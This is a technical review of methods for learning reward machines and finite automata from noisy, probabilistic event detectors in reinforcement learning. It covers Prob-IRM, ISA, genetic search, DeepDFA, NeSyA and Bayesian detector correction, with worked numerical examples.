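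With a new machine, the agent has to relearn its policy from scratch, because the old policy took a belief over the old machine's states as input, and the same inputs now refer to different states.

The 2024 version stored its policy in a table, so it had to round beliefs to a limited set of values and worked only on grids. The 2026 version uses neural policies, which remove both restrictions. It also collects episodes in parallel, so it has many more traces at each check. Parac and colleagues say this is why the number of revisions no longer depends noticeably on the noise level. In their test of reward shaping on the Coffee task, a single search was enough at every noise level.

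### Results with noise on the first event

The 2026 experiments cover three tasks in OfficeWorld and three in WaterWorld. The OfficeWorld tasks are Coffee, CoffeeMail and VisitABCD, which requires the agent to visit four marked cells in order. Parac and colleagues ran each OfficeWorld experiment on five sets of ten random maps. Episodes last at most 500 steps, or 1,000 for VisitABCD.

WaterWorld has continuous positions and speeds. The agent is a ball that drifts among 12 others, two of each of six colours, and pushes itself in one of four directions. The propositions are the colours it touches. The RGB task requires touching red, green and blue in that order, and RGBC adds cyan at the end. RG-B requires red before green, with blue at any point. Episodes last at most 150 steps, and each experiment used five random seeds.

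In the main tests, only the detector for the first event in the task is noisy, except in CoffeeMail, where the coffee and mail detectors are both noisy. The detector confidence is 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. At 0.8, one detection in five is false. The settings came from a random search on the Coffee task and stayed the same for the other five tasks.

Parac and colleagues compare Prob-IRM with three alternatives:

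- ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, takes the detectors' hard output as correct and must fit every trace.
- A handwritten machine, which is correct for the task, runs on the same soft labels and gives the agent a belief.
- A recurrent policy has no machine. It receives the observations and the soft labels and has to remember what matters.

The table describes how the three learners did. The handwritten machine is the standard of comparison for Prob-IRM.

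| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Matches the handwritten machine, after slower learning | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Never reaches the goal consistently |
| CoffeeMail | Comparable to the handwritten machine | Good at 1.0, worse than on Coffee with noise | Fails |
| VisitABCD | Solves the task at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, does not converge with noise | Fails |
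| RGB | Close to the handwritten machine | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Learns much more slowly |
| RG-B | Matches the handwritten machine, equally fast | Worse with noise | Succeeds, but more slowly |
| RGBC | Solves the task at every confidence | Fails even at 1.0 | Makes no progress |

On VisitABCD at 0.8, one particularly difficult seed accounts for the drop. On RGBC at 1.0, ISA fails because of the parallel setup, not noise. ISA normally revises its machine after each contradictory trace, but the parallel setup adds all the contradictory traces from a batch at once, and the resulting search times out. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had better results with ISA on the original schedule.

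ISA clearly declines under noise in the other five tasks, but this does not show how much the probabilities contribute. Unlike Prob-IRM, ISA discards the probabilities and must fit every trace, and either difference could explain the decline. A smaller test that applies thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 within Prob-IRM comes closer to separating the two effects.

The recurrent policy had access to the probabilities but still failed on four of the six tasks, so the probabilities are not enough for an agent that must work out the task's structure from rewards alone. It did better on the three-colour tasks in WaterWorld, where episodes are much shorter than in OfficeWorld.

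### When the learned machine beats the correct one

When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, the agent earned a higher return on Coffee with the machine Prob-IRM learned than with the handwritten one, which Parac and colleagues had included as an upper bound. Belief shifted into u_A more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended falsely and the policy was easier to learn.

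A single false coffee detection can end an episode wrongly. Suppose every detection has a confidence of 0.8 and the coffee detector fires falsely. The handwritten machine then assigns a belief of 0.8 to u₁. If the agent next walks through the office, the office detection moves 0.8 of that belief to u_A, which gives u_A a belief of 0.64. This is above the limit of one half, so the episode ends although the agent never had coffee.

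False detections are common enough to matter. With two coffee machines in 108 cells and a confidence of 0.8, an agent that wanders for 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of at least one false coffee detection.

A machine that accepts later does less harm, because the environment still ends the episode when the agent actually delivers the coffee. Even a machine that wrongly required two visits to the office would avoid the false ending in this example.

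The samples may push the learner in that direction. When an unfinished episode has a false coffee detection followed by a real office detection, about 64 per cent of its samples contain coffee followed by the office. These are unfinished examples of ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, and they count against the true machine. With enough of them, the learner can lower its score by choosing a machine that requires something more.

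The main results for Prob-IRM measure return rather than whether it recovers the true machine. A direct test of recovery would be to run the learned and handwritten machines on the true labels, which a simulator can supply, and check whether they reach the same outcomes.

### Detectors trained on data

Artificial noise of a fixed size differs from the errors of a real classifier, so Parac and colleagues repeated the Coffee experiment with their trained linear classifiers. These classifiers miss some events and report others that didn't happen, and they are more reliable for some events than others. They can also report any of the eight events at any time, including the five that don't matter for the task.

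The F1 score measures each detector's quality as the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of detections that are correct) and recall (the fraction of events detected). Averaged over ten runs, it ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for the mail, with 0.72 for the office and 0.94 for coffee. The two least reliable detectors, those for decorations and the office, detect the events that end a Coffee episode. In the worst run, the decoration detector scored only 0.40.

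Neither agent did well. The one with the handwritten machine settled below the best possible return, and the one that learned its machine ended slightly lower. Most of the loss therefore came from acting on such unreliable labels, and learning the machine added little to it. Prob-IRM is unlikely to do much better without better detectors or a better way to track the machine's state.

### Longer tasks

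Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on tasks where the agent has to visit cells in order, varying the number of cells and keeping detector confidence at 0.8. Agents performed well on sequences of up to three cells, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five.

They attribute this to a shortage of goal traces without errors, because the probability of sampling one falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each required event appears in a sample with probability 0.8, the sample contains all of them 51 per cent of the time for three events, 41 per cent for four and 33 per cent for five.

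That decline is too gradual to explain the collapse alone. Longer tasks also take more steps, which gives the detectors more chances to report false events. An untrained agent completes these tasks less often, so the learner starts with fewer successes. As the samples become more varied, each distinct trace has fewer copies and is more likely to fall below the minimum penalty, so the learner loses evidence when it already has the least.

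Drawing more than ten samples would not help much with this, because the minimum applies to a trace's share of the total weight, which would stay about the same. Lowering the minimum would keep more of the evidence but give ILASP more examples to process.

### The cost of the search

ILASP's share of the total training time shows how quickly the search becomes harder. The table gives averages over runs, with the highest single run at 0.8 in the last column:

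| Task | Confidence 1.0 | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.8 | Highest at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| CoffeeMail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% | 75.42% |
| RGB | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% | 7.10% |
| RG-B | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% | 2.23% |
| RGBC | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% | 30.66% |

For short tasks, the search takes almost no compute. For VisitABCD, the search's share was about 150 times as large at a detector confidence of 0.8 as with perfect detectors. RG-B is an exception, where the share was highest with perfect detectors.

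Parac and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. First, the number of examples grows throughout training, so each search is harder than the last. Second, ILASP guarantees that its answer has the lowest possible score by raising a limit on the score step by step until a solution exists. Some noisy examples contradict each other, which makes a high score unavoidable, so the solver has to work through more steps.

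Parac and colleagues also compromised on the total penalty, setting it to 3,200 because ILASP then consistently found a solution within its 60-minute limit.

### The lost guarantee

Because its penalties are finite, Prob-IRM is not guaranteed to stop revising its machine. It may choose a new machine with a lower total score even if that machine fails to explain an example that the old one explained.

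In the corridor with a goal at either end, where the total penalty is 10 and each edge adds 6 to the objective, this makes the agent relearn endlessly even with perfect detectors. The agent first reaches end A, and ILASP learns a machine that accepts A. The agent then reaches end B. Each trace now has a penalty of 5, which is less than the 6 that a second edge would add, so the learner keeps its current machine.

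The next visit to B changes the penalties to about 3 for A and 7 for B. A second edge would add 6 to the total that ILASP minimizes, but a machine that accepts only B adds just the penalty of about 3 for A, so ILASP switches to B. After two more visits to A, the penalties are 6 for A and 4 for B, and ILASP switches back to A.

The switches become rarer because penalties are whole numbers. At 5 to 5 neither machine has the advantage, and the penalties only become 6 to 4 when one end accounts for at least 55 per cent of the traces. Before each switch, the less common end therefore has to grow to at least 11/9 times the other's count, so the number of traces required grows exponentially with the number of switches.

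This cycle can occur only if the penalty for adding an edge is larger than the whole penalty for the less common end. With a total penalty of 3,200, an edge with a penalty of 6 would be worth adding once the traces it explained accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the total. The agent's behaviour also makes cycling less likely, because a trained policy tends to settle on one route and the mix of traces then stops changing.

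A more likely consequence in practice is that the learner drops a rare but real part of the task. If agents almost never take the second route to a goal, or rarely meet one kind of dead end, a simpler machine that ignores it can have the lower score. A learner required to fit every trace would keep that branch, but with noisy labels it would also have to fit detection errors. No setting of the penalties fully removes this conflict, because a rare event and a rare error can leave the same trace.

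### Replacing or refining the solver's search

Exact search takes increasing amounts of computation, which is one reason to try a heuristic search. A genetic local search keeps a population of candidate machines, combines and mutates them, and improves each candidate with small changes such as redirecting one transition. It can return a usable machine at any time, but unlike ILASP it cannot guarantee that no better one exists.

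Probabilistic Induction with Genetic Local Search (PI-GLS), which Zhu and coauthors proposed in 2026, applies this idea to noisy labels. Much like Prob-IRM, it uses Bayesian inference to handle uncertain labels, samples symbolic traces from them, induces a machine with logic programming, and shapes the agent's reward with a belief over machine states. It adds a genetic local search that refines the machine's structure. On benchmark tasks, PI-GLS learned faster and was more robust to detector noise, and it performed as well as handwritten machines even under severe noise. Matching handwritten machines does not show that the search recovers the true structure, because a wrong machine can outperform a handwritten one under noise.

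Evidence for the search method on its own comes from a related problem. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing potential-based reward automata in partially observable reinforcement learning*, used genetic local search to infer reward automata in grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They compressed the agent's trajectories to reduce computation, then searched for a small automaton that maximises the log-likelihood of future observations. Their search outperformed the other heuristic methods they tested in learning speed and total reward. However, the difficulty in those tasks comes from what the agent cannot see, so the result may not carry over to detectors that misreport events.

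A heuristic search could also do without sampling. ILASP needs hard examples because it reasons about many possible machines at once. A genetic or local search always works with a complete candidate machine, so it can run the belief update on the soft traces and compute p_i(M) exactly, in time proportional to the length of the episode. It could then use the log-likelihood as its objective, which rewards well-calibrated predictions where expected consistency may not, and it would not need to discard improbable hard traces. However, each candidate requires a pass through all the data, and a search that changes one transition at a time may need a great many candidates.

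## Differentiable automata trained on soft symbol sequences

A local search tries transitions one at a time because a transition either exists or does not. If each transition instead has an adjustable probability, the learner can calculate how a small change to each probability would affect the likelihood of the observed outcomes, and use gradient descent to adjust them all at once. Training changes only the automaton, not the detector. When training ends, the learner has to convert the probabilities into definite transitions.

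### The model

The automaton reads one symbol per step from a finite alphabet. A soft symbol x_t is a probability distribution over that alphabet, so its entries sum to 1, whereas the probabilities in a soft label need not.

Each symbol σ has its own matrix T[σ]. The entry in row u and column u′ is the probability that the automaton moves from state u to state u′ on reading σ. To keep every row a valid distribution, the learner stores unrestricted numbers θ and passes them through a softmax:

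T[σ](u, u′) = exp(θ[σ](u, u′)/τ) / Σ_v exp(θ[σ](u, v)/τ)

The temperature τ works as it does in calibration: lowering it makes the probabilities more extreme. At each step, the learner averages the matrices, weighting each by the probability of its symbol, and multiplies the state vector by the result:

h_t = h_{t−1} × Σ_σ x_t(σ) T[σ]

The output is y = Σ_u h_n(u) v(u), where v(u) is the probability that state u accepts. If every matrix row is one-hot (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), this is the belief update for an ordinary automaton. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses the same matrices and makes the detector trainable too.

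### A forward pass and its gradient

Consider an automaton with two states that should record whether the agent has collected coffee. It starts in u₀ and accepts in u₁. The two symbols are "coffee" and "nothing", and partway through training the matrices are:

| From | Coffee: to u₀ | Coffee: to u₁ | Nothing: to u₀ | Nothing: to u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| u₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

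A successful episode has two steps. The detector gives coffee a probability of 0.7 at the first step and reports "nothing" with certainty at the second. The state vector after the first step is

0.7 × (0.4, 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.8, 0.2) = (0.52, 0.48)

After the second step, the probability of u₁ is 0.52 × 0.2 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.536. This is the probability that the automaton assigns to success.

The gradient for each matrix entry is

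∂y/∂T[σ](u, u′) = Σ_t x_t(σ) × h_{t−1}(u) × β_t(u′)

where β_t(u′) is the probability of success from state u′ after step t, as in expectation–maximisation. Since each row must sum to 1, the useful quantity is the effect of shifting probability from the u₀ column to the u₁ column.

After the first step, the chance of success is 0.9 from u₁ and 0.2 from u₀, so the credit to assign is the difference, 0.7. The coffee matrix receives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of it and the "nothing" matrix 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With a hard "coffee" symbol, the coffee matrix would receive all 0.7. An uncertain symbol therefore spreads the credit in proportion to the detector's probabilities. At the second step, all the credit goes to the "nothing" matrix, 0.52 to its first row and 0.48 to its second. The second row of the coffee matrix receives no credit, because the automaton could not have been in u₁ when the coffee reading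 arrived.

On its own, this success raises every transition into u₁ that might have been used, including the wrong one from u₀ on "nothing". An unsuccessful episode corrects that. Suppose the detector reports "nothing" twice with certainty and the task remains unfinished. The automaton gives this outcome a probability of 0.66. The table shows how much the log-likelihood changes per unit of probability shifted towards u₁:

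| Transition into u₁ | Successful episode | Unfinished episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From u₀ on coffee | +0.91 | 0 | +0.91 |
| From u₀ on nothing | +1.36 | −2.27 | −0.91 |
| From u₁ on nothing | +0.90 | −0.30 | +0.59 |

All three totals are in the right direction, because coffee should lead to u₁, "nothing" should leave the automaton in u₀, and an automaton in u₁ should stay there.

If the coffee reading had been 0.4, thresholding would have turned both episodes into "nothing, nothing" with opposite outcomes, and the coffee matrix would have received no gradient. With the soft symbol, the coffee transition still receives +0.62, while the total for "nothing" from u₀ is only +0.07. The weaker detection therefore provides weaker evidence, but what the learner learns about coffee is still correct.

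### Training and reading off a DeepDFA

DeepDFA, Umili and Capobianco's method, trains this model on sequences that a target automaton has accepted or rejected. It minimises the cross-entropy between y and the true answer, which is the negative log-likelihood of the outcomes. The user must choose the maximum number of states.

A softmax row is never exactly one-hot, so the trained model is still a probabilistic automaton, and rounding it at the end can change its behaviour. Using a low temperature τ from the start can prevent learning, because the gradient for a two-entry row contains the factor p(1 − p)/τ, where p is one of the two probabilities. If the two logits differ by 2, this factor is about 0.1 at a temperature of 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at a temperature of 0.1. Training at such a low temperature would therefore leave the matrices close to their random initial values.

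DeepDFA starts at a temperature of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999 after each pass through the data. Training lasts at most 200 passes, so the temperature never falls below about 0.82. That drop raises a probability of 0.88 only to 0.92, so most of the sharpening must come from larger logits. Umili and Capobianco report that the soft and discrete versions begin to have the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8.

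To read off the automaton, they evaluate the matrices at a temperature of 0.00001, which in effect keeps only the largest entry in each row. Hopcroft's algorithm then merges states that would give the same answer on every possible continuation, so the learner can start with many more states than it needs.

### Results with clean and flipped outcomes

Umili and Capobianco first tested DeepDFA on the seven Tomita languages. They trained it on strings of up to 30 symbols and tested it on strings of 90. DeepDFA and an exact SAT-based learner both reached 100 per cent accuracy with the correct number of states on every language.

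Accuracy is weak evidence in this test, and the number of states is more informative. On the second Tomita language, an older neural method also scored 100 per cent, although its automaton had one state and the target has three. A one-state automaton gives the same answer to every string, so all the test strings for that language must have had the same correct answer.

After 1 per cent of the training outcomes were flipped, the SAT-based learner ran out of memory on five languages. On the other two, it returned automata with 12 and 10 states, where the targets have two and three. DeepDFA kept its 100 per cent accuracy. The main results also report the correct state counts for DeepDFA, but the appendix lists three states instead of four for one language. On that language, DeepDFA tolerated error rates of up to 15 per cent.

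The random automata were a harder test. Umili and Capobianco generated five for each combination of size and alphabet. They gave DeepDFA 100 states, or 200 for the largest targets. The SAT column shows the smallest automaton that fits the clean data, which is often smaller than the nominal target because some generated states are redundant.

| Target states | Symbols | SAT-based, clean: states | DeepDFA, clean: states | DeepDFA, 1% flipped: states | DeepDFA, 1% flipped: accuracy |
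|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 3 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 37.2 | 95.1% |
| 20 | 2 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 18.4 | 18.7 | 34.9 | 96.0% |
| 30 | 2 | out of memory | 22.6 | 22.6 | 99.6% |
| 30 | 3 | out of memory | 28.0 | 55.1 | 98.7% |

On clean data, DeepDFA was at least 99.9 per cent accurate in every row. It was also much faster than the exact search on the larger targets that both could solve. With 20 states and three symbols, DeepDFA took 55 seconds and the exact search took 857. But the figures for clean data average only the best five of ten runs, while those for data with flipped outcomes average all ten.

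With three symbols, flipping 1 per cent of the outcomes roughly doubled or tripled the number of states in the learned automata. They no longer had the target's structure, though their accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. In the reward machine problem, only the symbols are uncertain, not the outcomes, but a misread symbol can have a similar effect by attaching the wrong outcome to a sequence.

### The test with noisy symbols

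Another experiment by Umili and Capobianco is closer to learning from soft traces. They represented each training symbol as a one-hot vector, such as (1, 0), and added Gaussian noise to each entry. DeepDFA received the noisy vectors, but the SAT-based learner can't use them, so it received the nearest one-hot vectors, a form of thresholding. As the noise increased, DeepDFA's accuracy on the Tomita languages fell more gradually than the SAT-based learner's.

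The comparison favours keeping the soft values, but it has the same weakness as the one between Prob-IRM and ISA, because the SAT-based learner, like ISA, must fit every sequence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the nearest one-hot vector is wrong for about 8 per cent of symbols, and about 92 per cent of 30-symbol strings contain an error. An exact learner would struggle badly at that error rate for reasons unrelated to the lost probabilities. Training DeepDFA on the thresholded symbols would have separated the effect of losing the probabilities from the effect of requiring an exact fit.

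The noisy vectors are not calibrated probabilities either. An entry can be negative or greater than 1, and the paper describes no step that corrects this. For two equally common symbols a and b and noise of variance s², Bayes' rule gives

P(a | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_a − x_b)/s²))

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the vector (0.7, 0.3) corresponds to a probability of 0.83 for the first symbol, and (1.3, −0.2) to 0.998. DeepDFA might do better with these posterior probabilities than with the raw values, and they would model a calibrated detector more realistically.

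### Learning exact automata from short sequences

The strongest recent results for this kind of model use symbols that are known with certainty. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains automata to do arithmetic by moving around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. One of its models has a softmax transition matrix for each symbol, much like DeepDFA. It learned binary addition from 25 to 75 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits, and many versions then added 5,000-digit numbers without error. The longest of these runs takes about 50 million steps.

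After further training to sharpen the probabilities, they kept the largest entry for each transition. They proved that the resulting automata correctly add and multiply binary numbers and simulate any binary Turing machine, on inputs of every length. However, the training data showed the correct action at every step, while a reward machine learner may get only one outcome for a whole episode.

Papazov and colleagues also show that their data did not determine the correct automaton, which has 11 states. They constructed a 14-state automaton that matches every example of binary addition with up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. Their larger models were big enough to represent this wrong solution, yet five of the six configurations they tried for addition reached the 5,000-digit limit. Gradient descent evidently favoured the general rule, but they do not know why, or whether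 it would do so reliably elsewhere.

*Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) uses a different method to obtain sharp transitions. Alternating automata can follow several branches at once and require either one or all of them to accept. Training began with soft decisions on sequences of up to 10 symbols, then raised the maximum length to 25 and 50 while gradually sharpening the decisions. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on the more complex of two configurations. The paper concludes that training recovered the exact structure, but high accuracy does not guarantee this, as DeepDFA's oversized automata show.

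### One symbol per step

DeepDFA reads exactly one symbol per step, whereas a reward machine reads a set of propositions. The direct solution is to treat each possible set as a symbol, but n propositions then produce 2ⁿ symbols. OfficeWorld's eight propositions need 256 matrices, one for each symbol. With 100 states, these matrices contain 2.56 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 20,000 for a two-symbol alphabet.

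Most of these matrices would get little or no training. If coffee and mail never occur together, for example, the matrix for {coffee, mail} would stay near its random starting values. Taking the largest entry in each row would still produce a definite transition, but without evidence for it. Such transitions can stop Hopcroft's algorithm from merging two states that differ only on labels the environment never produces.

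A table with one matrix per label also can't generalize across labels. Learning that {coffee} leads to u₁ doesn't change the matrix for {coffee, mail}, whereas a rule that requires only coffee applies to all 128 labels that contain it.

In many environments, the learner can shorten the list of labels by leaving out those that cannot occur. In a 2026 follow-up with Francesco Argenziano, Umili and Capobianco apply DeepDFA to surveillance videos of two people. Nine propositions describe whether each person is inactive, active, walking or running, and whether the two are close together. They allow 512 labels, but each person is always doing exactly one of the four activities, so only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 can occur.

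The learner must then convert the detectors' outputs into probabilities over the possible labels. In the earlier example where coffee and office never share a cell but both detectors report 0.5, removing the impossible combination and rescaling gives one third each to coffee, office and neither.

### Transitions written as formulas

Symbolic automata avoid the long list by attaching a logical formula to each transition. Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, combine such an automaton with a neural detector. Their example concerns a driver who must not be going fast at the step after being tired or meeting a blocked road. While this restriction applies, it continues for another step if the formula

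not fast and (tired or blocked)

is true. Suppose the detector reports 0.8 for tired, 0.3 for blocked and 0.6 for fast. The probability of the formula is the total probability of the labels that satisfy it:

- {tired}: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- {blocked}: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- {tired, blocked}: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

The sum is 0.344. This calculation is called weighted model counting because it adds up the weights of a formula's models, which are the labels that make the formula true. The same calculation gives the other two entries in the row, a 0.056 chance that the restriction ends and a 0.6 chance of a violation. The row sums to 1 because exactly one of the three formulas must be true.

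Listing every label would again take exponential time, so Manginas and colleagues first compile each formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Here the circuit computes 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.344. Compiling a complicated formula can take a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size. *Time to Reason* (2026) reimplements the method this way, compiling only the formulas on the transitions and using them to fill a matrix at each step. It avoids compiling the states and formulas together, which can be inefficient for large automata.

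The matrix for the Coffee task works the same way. Its entry c(1 − o)(1 − d) is the weighted model count of "coffee and not office and not decoration".

In NeSyA the automaton is given, and gradient descent trains only the detector. The follow-up to DeepDFA lists DeepDFA as learnable and NeSyA as not, although its own experiments also use given automata. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) likewise uses DeepDFA to build known rules into a model of business processes. Weighted model counting solves the alphabet problem for a known machine. Learning the formulas is harder, because changing "coffee" to "coffee and not office" is a discrete edit with no gradient.

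A learner could combine the two methods by fixing a short list of mutually exclusive formulas, computing their probabilities by model counting, and using those probabilities as DeepDFA's soft symbols. Five formulas would be enough for the Coffee task: one for a decoration, and four for coffee alone, the office alone, both, or neither when there is no decoration. But choosing the formulas requires knowing beforehand which propositions matter, and finding that out is part of inferring the machine.

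### Poor local optima and surplus states

Gradient descent can stop at an automaton that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists. Giving the model extra states makes this less likely, since it has more ways to represent the solution. For one 20-state target, Umili and Capobianco needed at least 70 states to get their best results. But the learner then has much more capacity than it needs, and the training objective doesn't penalize using it.

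On clean data, Hopcroft's algorithm removed nearly all the surplus states. With flipped outcomes, some of the surplus states fit the errors. These states produce different outputs on some continuations, so minimisation has to keep them. A penalty on size, like ILASP's, might help, but the number of states is discrete and would need a differentiable substitute.

Optimisation can be difficult even without noisy data. Papazov and colleagues could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic with their softmax model. A version without the softmax, whose matrices can contain any numbers, learned both decimal tasks, but they had to cluster its internal states to extract an automaton. The softmax constraint makes the matrices easy to read but apparently also makes them harder to train.

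### Fading gradients

To learn that coffee matters, the learner has to trace a success at the end of an episode back to the step where the agent collected the coffee. In the two-state example, each intervening "nothing" step multiplies the difference between the two states by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. About 0.00002 of the difference remains after 30 such steps, and practically none remains after 250, the length of an OfficeWorld episode.

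Sharper matrices preserve more of the difference. If "nothing" left the automaton in its current state with probability 0.99, the difference would be multiplied by 0.98 at each step, and about 0.6 per cent of it would remain after 250 steps. Training is therefore hardest at the start, when the rows are still soft. Starting with short episodes helps, as does fixing the "nothing" matrix so that it never changes the state. Fixing the matrix is the soft equivalent of deleting empty labels, and it rules out tasks in which waiting matters.

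Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, note that gradients through long simulated trajectories can vanish or explode, and describe methods that split the trajectory into shorter segments. With probability matrices, differences between states can shrink during the backward pass but never grow. Splitting an episode is also harder for a reward machine learner, because the only outcome it has for the earlier segments is that the task was still unfinished.

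### When rounding changes the automaton

The soft model can classify strings more accurately than the automaton extracted from it, although Umili and Capobianco argue that annealing turns the network into an automaton during training and so leaves no gap between the two. In their appendix, the soft model with 100 states, trained on clean data from the third Tomita language, classified 99.3 per cent of the training strings correctly, and the extracted automaton 90.4 per cent. With flipped outcomes on the second language, the figures were 97.1 and 83.3 per cent. Models with ten states had little or no gap in either case.

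Uncertain symbols are another reason for the soft model to stay soft. In the earlier three-episode example, the best-fitting probability of accepting the office without coffee was about 0.495. Rounding it down gives machine A, which requires coffee, and lowers the likelihood from 0.239 to 0.154. If slightly different readings had put the probability just above one half, rounding would have given machine B, which ignores coffee. Annealing would force a choice between the two machines without adding evidence for either.

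Papazov and colleagues add a penalty of 1 − Σ_i p_i² for each distribution and gradually increase its weight. The penalty is 0.5 for two equal probabilities, about 0.02 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and zero only for a one-hot distribution. They also give a condition under which the soft and discrete versions always choose the same actions. The state vector must stay within ε of the discrete state, and the correct action must lead every alternative by more than ε plus an allowance for rounding errors.

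Sharp rows alone do not guarantee this, because small errors can accumulate. If each step leaked one ten-millionth of the correct state's probability to wrong states and none of it returned, the correct state would lose almost all its probability over 50 million steps. Papazov and colleagues therefore assume that the leakage stays bounded and support the assumption with experiments. Errors have much less time to accumulate in episodes of a few hundred steps. However, uncertain symbols spread the state vector even when every row is one-hot, so the condition would often fail for soft traces.

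A learner can at least measure the effect of rounding. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts failures of language-model agents, trains an automaton in the style of DeepDFA, keeps the largest entry in each row, drops unreachable states, and then re-estimates the failure risk of each remaining state on separate data. The corresponding check for a reward machine is to run the discrete machine on held-out soft traces with the ordinary belief update and compare its likelihood with the soft model's. The learner could also train from several random starts and keep the discrete machine that has the highest likelihood on those traces.

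## Learning the detector and the machine together

Training only the automaton leaves the detector's mistakes in place. A learner can also correct the detector, using whether the agent completed the task as evidence. If the agent completed the Coffee task, it probably collected coffee, even if the detector gave coffee a low probability.

### Revising an event's probability after the outcome

Suppose the detector reports probability p for an event at one step. Let s₁ be the probability of the observed outcome if the event happened at that step, and s₀ the probability of the same outcome if it did not. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

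q = p × s₁ / [p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀]

Statisticians call this smoothing, because it revises the estimate for one moment using evidence that arrived later. The learner gets s₁ and s₀ from the forward belief b and the backward quantity β of expectation–maximisation:

s₁ = Σ_u Σ_L b_{t−1}(u) × P_t(L | event) × β_t(δ(u, L))

P_t(L | event) is the probability of label L given that the event is true, and s₀ is the same sum given that the event is false.

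For example, suppose the agent passes two places that might have a coffee machine and then enters the office. The detectors report coffee at 0.40 in the first step, coffee at 0.20 in the second, office at 0.95 in the third, and zero for everything else. The episode succeeds. Under machine A, which requires coffee and then the office, an agent that collected coffee at the first step succeeds with probability 0.95. An agent that did not must have collected it at the second step, so its probability of success is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The revised probability of coffee at the first step is

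0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.19) = 0.77

The same calculation for the other steps, and for an episode that ended unfinished, gives:

| Event | Detector's report | After a success | After an unfinished episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, step 1 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Coffee, step 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Office, step 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |

The revision comes too late to help the agent in that episode, but the learner can train the detector on it. If a neural detector turns a logit into p, the gradient of the outcome's log-likelihood with respect to that logit is q − p. Here the success raises the first coffee logit by 0.37 times the learning rate and the second by 0.18 times the learning rate.

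The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the machine. Under machine B, which requires only the office, s₁ and s₀ are equal for coffee, so the probability of coffee stays at 0.40 whatever the outcome. Under a wrong machine that required mail, the correction would raise the probability of mail after each success. If the learner then trained its detector on those revised probabilities, the detector would report mail more often, and the next search would find more support for the wrong machine.

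### A map that improves with each reading

An agent can also correct a detector's errors without the machine, by combining repeated readings of the same place. Verginis and colleagues do this with a map that holds a probability for each proposition in each cell. At every step, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the sensors' true- and false-positive rates.

An agent that waits on the coffee machine for ten steps therefore has ten readings of one fact, whereas the independent belief update would count them as ten separate chances of having found coffee. Combining repeated readings makes even poor sensors useful. Suppose a coffee detector fires on 60 per cent of its readings of a coffee cell and on 40 per cent of its readings elsewhere. Each detection multiplies the odds of coffee by 1.5, and each reading without a detection divides them by 1.5. After 100 readings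 of a coffee cell, 60 of them detections, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. As before, this works only if the errors are independent.

The agent keeps two versions of this map, one that it uses to label its traces and one that it updates with every new reading. The learner rounds the probabilities in the first map at 0.5 and passes any trace that contradicts the current machine to a SAT solver. After each episode, it compares the two maps using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the total over all cells and propositions reaches a threshold (10⁻⁵ in the experiments), the newer map replaces the older one. The learner then discards its machine, its stored traces and what it has learned about acting, because all three depended on the old labels.

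Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy under two conditions. The rounded map must be correct in every cell from some episode onwards, and episodes must be as long as the proof of Xu and colleagues requires, which is far longer than any real episode. They do not prove that the updates satisfy the first condition, but they support it with plots for randomly chosen error rates. In these plots, the estimates approach the truth if the sensors fire at different rates when a proposition is true and when it is false.

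Verginis and colleagues ran experiments on house floor plans and two grid worlds. In the first house task, the agent had to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. They tested four sensor models on 75 floor plans, with five runs on each. Two came from a neural network that predicted room types, and the other two had random error rates. The learner inferred a machine on all 75 plans with every model, and the median run reached full reward after 40,100 to 48,900 steps, depending on the model. With a random map that the agent never updated, the median was 189,900 steps, even after they removed 12 plans on which the search took too long. On a harder task, the learner without updates inferred no machine.

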